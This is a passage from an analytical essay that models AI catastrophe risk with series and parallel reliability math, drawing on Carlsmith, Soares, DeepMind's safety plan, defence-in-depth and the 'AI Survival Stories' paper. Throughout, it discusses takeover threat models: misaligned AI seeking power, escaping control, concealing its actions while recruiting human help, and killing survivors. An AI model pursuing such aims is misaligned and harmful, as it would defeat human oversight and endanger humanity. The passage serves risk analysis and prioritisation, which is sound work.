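The 26% is uncertain. It includes only catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a permanent dictatorship might kill far fewer. Metaculus users also treated nuclear war and biological disasters as separate causes, so they may not have counted an AI-assisted pandemic as an AI catastrophe. Both problems make the total too low. Dividing by 65% makes it too high, because this assumes that no AI catastrophe happens before 2100 unless AGI arrives by 2070. Someone nearly certain of AGI by 2070 would divide by almost 100%, which would leave the total at about 17%.

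The entrants argue that an error in the 26% would scale every estimate by the same factor and leave the comparison unchanged. That is true of the 65%, but not of the dictatorships and AI-assisted pandemics missing from the total, because those mostly fall outside loss of control.

The comparison holds up well even if the entrants were wrong about recovery. If every loss-of-control catastrophe were unrecoverable, the two figures would be 9.1% and 6.0%. The comparison depends much more on the 35% share for loss of control, which is the entrants' own judgement. They used single numbers instead of ranges throughout, and they acknowledge that a proper uncertainty analysis might overturn their conclusion.

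### What closing one route buys

The entry's categories don't overlap, so removing one of them means subtracting its probability from the total:

| Category removed | Chance of no unrecoverable catastrophe | Chance of no catastrophe of either kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 74.0% |
| Loss of control | 94.0% | 83.1% |
| Everything else | 94.3% | 90.9% |

Closing either category is worth about the same to someone who cares only about unrecoverable catastrophes. To someone who also cares about recoverable ones, closing the second is worth almost twice as much.

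Subtraction overstates the benefit, but only slightly because the risks are small. A world that avoids losing control of AI in 2050 might still suffer a different catastrophe in the following decades. If the two dangers are independent and stay in the same proportion over time, eliminating the risk of losing control raises the chance of avoiding an unrecoverable catastrophe to 0.883^(6.0/11.7), or 93.8%, instead of the 94.0% that subtraction gives.

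If the routes are independent, closing one completely raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by that route's risk multiplied by the chance of surviving all the others. The risk from the other routes matters much more when it is large. With three routes of 10% each, closing one adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1 percentage points. With three of 60% each, closing one adds 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 9.6 points. Each route in the second example is six times as dangerous, but the gain from closing it is less than a fifth larger, because the other two will probably cause a catastrophe anyway.

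| Routes closed | Survival with three 10% routes | Survival with three 60% routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 6.4% |
| One | 81.0% | 16.0% |
| Two | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

When every route is dangerous, closing the first adds 9.6 points, the second 24 and the third 60. A pessimist working on one route therefore has a strong reason to care whether anyone is working on the others, but an optimist can mostly ignore this, because closing a 10% route adds between 8 and 10 points whatever happens to the rest. For three equal routes, closing the first adds the most, 14.8 points, when each has a risk of one in three.

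The entrants concluded that Open Philanthropy should spend more on AI-related nuclear war and pandemics. The size of these risks alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the best use of money also depends on how cheaply it can reduce each risk. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy already funded work on AI and biology, and that the defences against an AI-designed pandemic would be the familiar ones, such as early detection, quarantine and fast vaccine production. The entrants disagreed, since they thought AI might produce highly novel strains, but they accepted the commenter's point that they had left out cyberattacks.

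### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model "conjunctive" if the disaster requires several conditions at once, and "disjunctive" if any one of several conditions is enough. Survival is a parallel system in a conjunctive model of catastrophe and a series system in a disjunctive one.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the best-known conjunctive model of AI risk. It has six conditions, all of which have to hold by 2070:

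1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own strategic position.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways.
5. They gain so much power that humanity permanently loses its own.
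6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six conditions and got about 5%. Six probabilities of 61% would give the same result, so the catastrophe can be unlikely even if each condition is more likely than not. Multiplying is valid even if the conditions are related, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Carlsmith's lowest and highest plausible numbers gave results of about 1% and about 40%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The model leaves out every catastrophe that doesn't involve misaligned AI seeking power, so it estimates the danger on only part of one route.

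In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) reached a very different answer, putting the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He lists more than a dozen things that have to go right. For example, some strategy for using AGI safely has to exist, and a leading organisation has to accept it and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones while under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology.

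Soares leaves out misuse and lists only what it takes to survive misalignment. The items on his list all belong to that one route, rather than being separate routes like misuse and loss of control, so a single route can contain a long series system.

Soares acknowledges that his conditions are correlated, since a civilisation competent enough to solve one of the problems is more likely to solve the rest. He therefore thinks listing more problems can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

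Suppose, for example, that there are ten problems and a 10% chance that humanity is competent. A competent humanity solves each problem with probability 99%, and an incompetent one solves each with probability 50%. The chance of solving any given problem is then about 55%, and multiplying ten of those together gives 0.25%. But the true chance of solving all ten is 9.1%, nearly all of it from the competent case. With twenty problems, it is still 8.2%.

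Success on some of the listed items can also make up for failure on others. Soares notes that a good enough technical solution might compensate for poor teamwork or weak international coordination. A commenter, titotal, pointed out that the list never states its assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If the AI might lose, humanity could fail at several items on the list and still survive. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the assumption, arguing that human scientific ability is poor compared with what is possible.

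Kaj Sotala uses "disjunctive" for a different purpose. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he complains that most discussion follows one story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. A safeguard against escape seems to solve the whole problem if people plan only for that story, but AI could gain power in other ways. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four, including one in which businesses gradually hand over control because doing so is profitable. Sotala stresses that the four can overlap, since an AI system that gained power gradually might later find a way to gain much more. Adding up their probabilities would count such cases twice.

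### Splitting an event at will

Whether a model is conjunctive or disjunctive is by itself little guide to how likely the catastrophe is, because anyone can divide an event into as many "ands" and "ors" as they like. A disaster that needs ten conditions, each 99% likely given the earlier ones, is still about 90% likely, while one that can happen in ten ways, each 0.1% likely, has about a 1% chance.

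The same danger can also have both structures. Suppose that a single AGI project causes a catastrophe only if its AI is misaligned, escapes and is strong enough to win, and that the chance of all three is 5%. The chance that at least one of twenty independent projects ends in catastrophe is then 64%. The EA Forum article gives a similar example of a disaster that happens if conditions C₁ and C₂ both hold, or if C₃ holds alone.

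To check whether his answer depended on his wording, Carlsmith restated the argument in an appendix with only three premises, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this did much to rule out bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

A list of routes is informative if it changes what someone would estimate or do. It might include a danger that an earlier estimate left out, as the contest entry did with AI-assisted war. It might also separate dangers that need different evidence or safeguards. For example, it is useful to separate engineered pandemics that begin with a stolen AI model from those that begin with a public one, because better security at AI companies helps mainly with the first. Dividing pandemics by the day of the week they start would make the list longer but no more informative, because nobody would defend against them differently.

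### When routes share a cause

Calculations with several routes have so far mostly treated them as independent. If three routes each have a 60% chance of occurring, and they always occur together or not at all, the chance of survival is 40%, compared with 6.4% if they are independent. Overlap between routes raises the chance of survival, as it does in any series system. For three 10% routes, independence is close to the worst case, since survival would be only about 3 percentage points lower if the routes never coincided.

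Overlap also makes closing a single route less useful. If the three 60% routes always occur together, closing one or even two leaves survival at 40%. It is more useful to remove whatever makes them coincide.

Real routes probably share causes to some degree. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a reckless race between AI developers. Each of three routes has a 90% risk with a race and a 30% risk without one, so the average risk per route is still 60%. If the routes are otherwise independent, humanity has a 17.2% chance of surviving. Closing one route completely raises that to 25.0%, while preventing the race raises it to 34.3% without closing any route, which is about twice the increase.

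Reducing the risk from one route can also increase the risk from another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. If misalignment and misuse each carry a 10% risk, humanity survives both with probability 81%. Eliminating misalignment should raise that to 90%, but if it also raises the risk of misuse to 19%, the probability of survival stays at 81%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and that good governance will be essential in any case.

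### Harms that accumulate

All of these estimates assume that someone can identify the route a catastrophe took. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, doubts that this will always be possible. She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one sudden event such as an AI takeover ruins humanity's future, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses gradually weaken political and economic institutions. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

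A list of separate routes can miss this danger. An analyst who takes the harms one at a time would rate each as serious but survivable, and would probably conclude from the product of those ratings that humanity is safe. Suppose society can withstand any two of three disruptions but not all three, and that each has a 30% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of collapse is 2.7%. But if the first raises the chance of the second to 60%, and the two together raise the chance of the third to 90%, the chance that all three happen in that order is 16.2%. The lorry in the first section had a similar weakness, because each wheel that failed put more weight on the rest.

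In this example the harms are in parallel because collapse needs all three, so preventing any one prevents it. If several different combinations of harms could each cause collapse, preventing one harm would help less. Kasirzadeh's argument is conceptual and gives no probabilities, so it can't be used to work out how much to add to an estimate like the contest entry's. Bales (2025) explores a related threat using different evidence and regards the two accounts as complementary.

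Her argument also suggests that some items on the contest entry's list are not really routes. Propaganda that destroys public trust probably wouldn't end civilisation by itself, but it would make it harder to stop a pandemic, avoid a war or regulate a dangerous AI system. Treating it as a common cause of the other catastrophes would be more accurate than giving it its own share of the 6.0%.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

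Companies that build AI also have to decide which routes to work on. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AGI from seriously harming humanity. They group the dangers into four areas, according to which kinds of safeguard would help:

| Area | What happens | Role in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm | Main focus |
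| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend | Main focus |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing it | Out of scope |
| Structural risks | Harm arises from how many people, organisations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault | Out of scope |

Shah and colleagues say that the areas overlap and may not cover everything. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help steal its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), which would be both misalignment and misuse. The contest entry had to put each mixed case in one category so that its probabilities would add up. A company designing safeguards doesn't have to choose one category, and Shah and colleagues suggest using the safeguards for both areas in such a case.

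They leave out mistakes mainly because they think the risk is low. Ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary, and few settings allow a handful of innocent errors to cause a global disaster. They name two exceptions. An AI doing scientific research might invent something dangerous without realising it, and military competition might lead a country to deploy AI where errors would be catastrophic.

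Structural risks are out of scope because a developer can do little about them. These include a gradual handover of political and economic power to AI, dictatorships made permanent by AI surveillance, and AI that makes attack easier than defence. Shah and colleagues don't argue that the danger is small, but they expect most of these risks to need new norms or institutions, each designed for a particular problem.

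Because the areas are in series, the risks outside the plan limit how much it can achieve. Suppose the four areas are independent and each carries a 10% risk. Humanity's chance of surviving all of them is 65.6%, and a plan that eliminated misuse and misalignment would raise it to 81%. If the structural risk were 40% instead, with mistakes still at 10%, the same plan would raise survival only to 54%. Better alignment might reduce the structural risks a little by giving regulators more ways to control how AI behaves.

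One company can't eliminate even the two risks it concentrates on, misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues point out that if only some developers adopt safeguards against misuse, an attacker can switch to a less secure AI system. They consider governance at least as important as the technical work. Concentrating on those two risks is a reasonable choice for a company's engineers, but it leaves the structural risks to governments and other institutions.

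The plan has changed little in this respect. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still recommend the 2025 paper as the best statement of their team's overall vision. Most of the new work they describe addresses misalignment, for example by monitoring what AI systems write while reasoning and limiting the damage a misaligned system could do. Google DeepMind has also expanded its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the rules it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and released version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. An earlier update added harmful manipulation to the dangers the framework covers, which may help with the erosion of public trust that worries Kasirzadeh. The summary describes no programme aimed at structural risks as a whole, though other parts of Google may work on them.

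## Prevention, response and resilience as three layers

Knowing how dangerous a route is doesn't tell a planner which of its safeguards to strengthen. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, take up that problem for extinction risks of every kind, from asteroids to AI. They ask why so few of the things that go wrong in the world could kill everyone, and suggest that humanity has three layers of defence:

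- Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening at all.
- Response stops a catastrophe from becoming a global one that could threaten the future of civilisation.
- Resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction, because some people survive it and eventually rebuild.

If terrorists plan to release an engineered virus, the police might arrest them first. If not, health authorities might contain the outbreak, and if that fails too, isolated communities might outlive it. Any one of these would prevent extinction, so the layers are parallel. Resilience, the third layer, counts only against extinction or permanent collapse, since most of humanity may have died by the time it is needed.

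The probability p that a risk causes extinction is the product of three numbers:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. If c is 0.5, g is 0.2 and e is 0.1, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe, a 10% chance of a global one and a 1% chance of extinction.

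As with Carlsmith's six conditions, each probability assumes the risk has got past the earlier layers, so the layers don't have to be independent. Estimating e for a pandemic, for example, requires asking how well remote islands would keep out a disease that has already escaped every attempt to contain it, not just how well they keep out disease in general.

### How disasters start, spread and finish

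Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify each risk three times, according to how it gets through each layer.

The classes for prevention depend on who starts the disaster and whether they foresee or intend the harm. A "natural" risk is one that nobody starts. If a small group starts it, the risk is "unseen" when the group doesn't foresee the harm, an "accident" when it foresees the harm but doesn't intend it, and "malicious" when it intends the harm. The matching classes for large numbers of people are "latent", "commons" and "conflict". Climate change could be a latent risk if the climate is more sensitive than anyone expects, or a commons risk if countries understand the danger and still fail to cooperate.

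For response, risks fall into three classes according to how the damage grows. A "large" risk is global from the start, which leaves no time to respond. A "leverage" risk grows in one or a few big jumps, so there are few chances to stop it, but blocking a single jump can be enough. A "cascading" risk grows in many small steps, as an epidemic does, so there are usually more chances to stop it.

The classes for resilience depend on how the disaster kills the last survivors. It might be everywhere people could live ("ubiquity"), travel with people ("vector"), or involve someone deliberately hunting survivors down ("agency"). Survivors might also die out later because they can't live in the damaged environment ("habitat") or because society has lost an ability it needs ("capability").

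| Example | Start | Spread | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike blocks out the sun and ruins harvests | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, and a nuclear winter follows | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A proxy war turns nuclear, and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
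| An AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The two nuclear wars use the same weapons but call for different defences. More reliable early-warning systems would help prevent the first, and diplomacy would help prevent the second. Survivors of the first would mainly need food, while survivors of the second would need to keep the skills and institutions that recovery depends on.

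The AI example is difficult at every layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classed it as an "unseen" risk because nobody in 2020 knew of a machine learning algorithm that could behave that way. Many researchers now worry about something like it, so "accident" may now be the better label. That should make prevention a little easier, since people can prepare for a danger they foresee.

### Which layer to strengthen

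Halving any one of c, g or e halves the chance of extinction. In the example above, that would lower it from 1% to 0.5%.

Cutting a layer's failure probability by a fixed number of percentage points, however, reduces risk most when the cut goes to the strongest layer. If three layers fail with probabilities f₁, f₂ and f₃, lowering f₁ by d lowers the route's risk by d × f₂ × f₃, so the cut helps more when the other two layers are weak. With layers that fail at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, a cut of 0.05 lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.9% if it goes to the weakest layer, 0.75% if it goes to the middle one and 0.5% if it goes to the strongest.

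Reliability engineers capture this effect with a measure that Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969, which Rausand explains in *Component Importance*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. It is the rate at which a system's reliability rises as one component improves, and it equals the probability that that component determines whether the system works. In a parallel system, a component makes the difference only when all the others have failed. The layer that fails 10% of the time is decisive in 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of cases, while the one that fails half the time is decisive in only 2%. In a series system, the measure is highest for the weakest component. The people in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues who preferred to improve the weaker of two events would be making a much worse mistake in a parallel system.

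Strengthening the strongest layer is still poor advice in general, because equal cuts in failure probability rarely take the same effort. Lowering a layer's failure probability from 10% to 5% eliminates half of its remaining failures, while lowering it from 50% to 45% eliminates a tenth. Rausand also describes "criticality importance", which multiplies Birnbaum's measure by the component's own failure probability and divides the result by the system's failure probability. All components of a parallel system are equally important by this measure.

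Money should therefore go to the layer where it reduces the failure probability by the largest proportion. Suppose $30 million could lower the strongest layer's failure probability from 10% to 8%, or the weakest layer's from 50% to 35%. The first is a relative reduction of 20% and the second 30%, so the weakest layer is the better choice. Funding it would leave the route's risk at 0.7%, compared with 0.8% if the money went to the strongest layer.

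Cotton-Barratt and colleagues phrase the same rule as a question: which of the three probabilities can people halve most often? They suspect that a probability close to 100% is often hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe is almost certain to be global, and it isn't clear that any response could change that. They would spend the money on detecting and deflecting asteroids, and on securing food supplies for after an impact.

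The halvings are equivalent only for extinction. People who also care about smaller disasters have a reason to prefer the earlier layers:

| Failure probability halved | Catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Prevention | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Response | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Resilience | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |

The series formula extends Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' rule to dividing money between different risks, a case they don't work out. If one route carries a 10% risk and another 1%, humanity survives both with probability 89.1%. Halving the failure probability of any layer on the first route raises this to 94.05%, while doing the same on the second raises it to only 89.55%. The first halving adds eleven times as much to the probability of survival, so it is the better buy if it costs less than eleven times as much.

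They also leave out interactions between layers. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might strengthen the response but weaken resilience by slowing the search for a treatment. If improving one layer changes how often the others fail, halving that layer's failure probability no longer exactly halves the route's risk.

### When to spread the money

Parallel structure is not in itself a reason to fund every layer. Under the linear returns that Elga and colleagues assumed for separate risks, the best plan is to put everything into one layer. Suppose a planner can take six percentage points off three layers' failure probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Taking two points off each leaves a risk of 0.69%, while taking all six off the strongest layer leaves 0.4%. Each point taken off a layer's failure probability makes the next point a larger share of what remains, so the layer that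 was the best choice at first becomes an even better one. The reverse is true in a series system, so the best plan there can be to bring several risks down to the same level.

Ordinary diminishing returns may not change this. In an earlier example, each billion dollars halved one of two separate risks, of 10% and 5%, and the best plan divided the money. If these were instead the failure probabilities of two layers on one route, $2 billion would cut the route's risk to a quarter of its original level however the planner divided it. If one layer's failure probability were always cheaper to halve, all the money should go to that layer.

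Spreading the money pays when each further halving of the same layer costs more than the last. This is what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect, since planners do the easiest work first. Suppose the costs are as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Layer | First halving | Second halving | Third halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Response | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Resilience | 25 | 50 | 100 |

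With $10 million, the best plan is to spend it all on prevention. With $45 million, the best plan is to halve prevention's failure probability twice and response's once. Resilience is worth funding only once the budget reaches $70 million, which buys four halvings across the three layers and lowers a 1% risk to about 0.06%. Spending the same $70 million only on prevention would pay for three halvings and leave the risk at about 0.13%.

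Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend funding all three layers only when the total budget is fairly large and each layer has a decent chance of stopping the risk. Their advice is for humanity as a whole, so a small foundation can follow it by funding only the layer where the world can next halve the chance of failure for the least money.

### One strong layer or several weak ones

A layer that fails 1% of the time protects as well as two independent layers that each fail 10% of the time. Matching it with independent layers that each fail half the time would take seven. Chemical engineers use figures like these to decide how many safeguards a plant needs. A table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers gives rough values for a first estimate. In it, a relief valve, which releases dangerous pressure, fails in 1 case out of 100, and a plant's basic control system fails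 in 1 out of 10.

A single strong layer usually leaves less to maintain than several layers and creates fewer obstacles for legitimate users. It also avoids common-cause failure between layers.

It is hard to know whether a layer really is that strong. AIChE lists published failure probabilities for relief valves that range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, and its own figure assumes adequate design, inspection and maintenance. Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it useless. The layer that was supposed to fail 1% of the time then fails 10.9% of the time. The two weaker layers each fail 19% of the time, but both fail together only 3.6% of the time if their flaws are independent.

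A near-perfect layer is the better choice when there is strong evidence that it is near-perfect. If a layer otherwise fails once in a thousand cases and has only a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, its total failure probability is 1.1%, slightly lower than the 1.2% for the two weaker layers. Engineers can get such evidence for relief valves by testing thousands of them, but nobody can run repeated tests of humanity's resilience to a global catastrophe.

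### Shared layers

A safeguard that protects against more than one route is a shared layer. Resilience is the clearest example, because a community with its own food supply might survive a pandemic, a nuclear winter or an asteroid strike. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that some resilience measures target one risk and others apply across many. It uses "resilience" more broadly than Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, to include measures that make a shock less likely.

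Suppose three routes each have a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and resilience fails 10% of the time on each. Each route then carries a 1% risk of extinction, for a total of about 3%. Halving the chance that response fails on one route lowers the total to about 2.5%. Halving the chance that resilience fails lowers it to about 1.5%, because the improvement applies to all three routes. The improvement in resilience would therefore be worth up to three times as much money.

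Real shared layers don't protect equally well against every catastrophe. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which parts of the world could best withstand various global catastrophes, found no place that is resilient to all of them. Australia did well against the widest range, but even Australia would need continued trade and international cooperation. Isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation helped against many catastrophes, though some of these qualities conflict.

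Building special refuges may also add less than it seems. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, points out that a refuge matters only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. Many disasters would leave plenty of survivors elsewhere. Humanity already has refuges of a sort, including Swiss bunkers with room for the country's whole population, nuclear submarines that can stay underwater for more than 90 days, and over 100 largely uncontacted peoples. Beckstead thinks new refuges could still provide isolation and coordination after a food crisis or social collapse.

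*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that the same institutions and resources may support several layers. This sharing can be harmful when the layers protect against the same route to catastrophe. If one government agency runs both the pandemic response and the food reserves for survivors, its collapse would weaken two layers at once.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factors" for common causes, such as regional wars, that weaken defences on many routes to extinction but cannot cause it themselves. They illustrate compounding disasters with the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to Tenerife, and the congestion stopped planes from using separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. Similarly, a global catastrophe can leave humanity unable to survive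 a second one that it could otherwise have withstood. They consider it an open question whether it is better to reduce risk factors or to work on particular risks.

### Resilience against an intelligent adversary

Unlike an asteroid, a hostile AI system might look for survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that deliberate actors may get through the resilience layer more easily because they can anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them. Beckstead is more pessimistic. He groups runaway AI with alien invasion and thinks refuges would be of limited use against either, since such powerful forces could probably destroy any survivors easily.

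Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), by Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, is more hopeful. Vermeer and two colleagues tried to disprove the hypothesis that humans are too numerous, adaptable and dispersed for AI to wipe out. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if every nuclear weapon in the world were fired. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

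The team did find two plausible ways around this resilience. A combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, although the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The AI could also secretly have a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases produced, making the whole planet uninhabitable. In either case, it would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its actions, and keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer recommends measures that would lower extinction risk whether or not AI is the cause, such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting those gases and monitoring more closely for pandemics. These measures are shared layers too, but they belong mostly to prevention and response.

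The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI system wouldn't have to kill everyone directly. Conquerors usually take control by breaking the will or ability to resist. The reply's example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that had taken control of humanity could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. A commenter complained that the reply offered no concrete plan an AI could follow, but its main point doesn't depend on one. Being spread across the planet protects people much better from a sudden massacre than from being ruled. A permanent takeover would also be a catastrophe even if everyone survived.

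Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that resilience against a hostile AI is nevertheless neglected and worth investing in, partly because some defences can rely on physical limits that even a superintelligent system couldn't get around.

This disagreement affects how to divide a budget. Suppose that each of the three routes in the earlier example still has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, but one of them is a hostile AI against which resilience fails 90% of the time. The total risk of extinction is then 10.8%. Better shelters that halve the failure probability of resilience on the other two routes, but do nothing against the AI, lower the total only to 9.9%. Halving the chance that the AI causes a global catastrophe lowers it to 6.4%. If resilience failed against the AI only 10% of the time, as Vermeer originally hypothesized, the same shelters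 would reduce the risk of extinction by twice as much as the work on AI.

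## Four ways humanity might survive powerful AI

If survivors couldn't hide from a hostile AI, humanity's safety would depend on layers that act earlier. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four. They start from a short argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each could be false in two ways:

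- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some extremely powerful AI does have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Any one of these is enough, so the four are parallel layers. For example, if a ban holds forever, nobody needs to know how to align the systems it forbids.

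Cappelen and colleagues use "destroy" loosely to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude AI that takes over government but leaves people free in their private lives. They look ahead a few thousand years, and some of their arguments are much weaker over a shorter period.

### Multiplying the four failures

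The chance that AI destroys humanity is the product of four numbers:

P(destruction) = t × c × a × o

Here t is the chance that there is no technical plateau, c is the chance that a ban fails if there is no technical plateau, a is the chance that alignment fails if the ban fails too, and o is the chance that oversight fails if alignment has also failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, stopping at the first heads. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails.

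As with prevention, response and resilience, each probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a castaway whom either of two boat companies might rescue. The relevant probability for the second company is the chance that it sends a boat if the first one doesn't.

They work out the result for several imaginary people, who give each layer these chances of success:

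| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216.

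These results are correct, but Cappelen and colleagues make three mistakes in the text around them, in both the preprint and the published version. They say that someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working should put the chance of destruction between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be about 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power; 24% would be right if each layer had a 30% chance of working. They also say that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34.4%, a ratio of about 2.9. In the caption of their table, they multiply the layers' chances of success instead of failure, which would swap the optimist's result with the pessimist's.

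None of this affects their main conclusion that the chance of destruction is probably at least 5%. They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving humanity needs at least 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to get the risk below 5%. Fairly unreliable layers can meet this standard, because two layers that each work half the time provide 75% between them. Four layers that each work 53% of the time bring the risk just under 5%. The standard is much harder to meet for people who doubt the plateaus. Someone who shares the alignment fan's estimates for the plateaus needs 93% confidence in alignment or oversight.

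### Doubts that affect every layer

Suppose someone thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right. The overall risk is then the average of 0.01% and 65.6%, or 32.8%. Averaging their numbers for each layer first would give every layer a 50% chance of failing and put the risk at only 6.25%. That is too low because a failure of the technical plateau is evidence for the pessimist, which raises the chance that a ban also fails from 50% to 82%. If each earlier layer has failed, the chances of failure for alignment and oversight rise to about 89% and 90%. This kind of shared uncertainty makes a parallel system more dangerous, whereas it makes a series system, such as Soares's list of problems, safer.

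Cappelen and colleagues say that the layers face structurally independent challenges. They admit some overlap between alignment and oversight, since an AI system in conflict with humanity is both misaligned and harder to control.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, thinks the overlap is larger. People will probably rely on AI to oversee AI, and he assumes that this works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Starting from 50% for each layer, he divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. When alignment fails, the methods that need it fail too. This leaves oversight with a 25% chance and raises the risk of destruction from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third of oversight's chances depend on aligned AI and another third on a ban, the risk is 10.4%. (Grossi calls the rise to 9.4% an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.)

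His exact figures depend on how many kinds of oversight he lists. The original formula also uses the probability that oversight works after alignment has failed, so anyone who estimates this carefully has already allowed for his point. But people can easily forget the condition and give a number that is too high.

Alignment might also fail only in the most powerful systems. Researchers are working on "scalable oversight", in which people use weaker AI systems they trust to check stronger ones. If that works, the weaker systems could still help people oversee the stronger ones after alignment has failed in them.

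### The series system inside a layer

Oversight counts as one layer, but it contains a long series system. It has to stop every AI system that could destroy humanity and would try to, for as long as such systems exist.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this is possible for thousands of years. Every safety technique relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor who might miss a warning or a shutdown switch that might not work. If p is the chance of disaster in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ:

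| Risk per year | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 74.1% |

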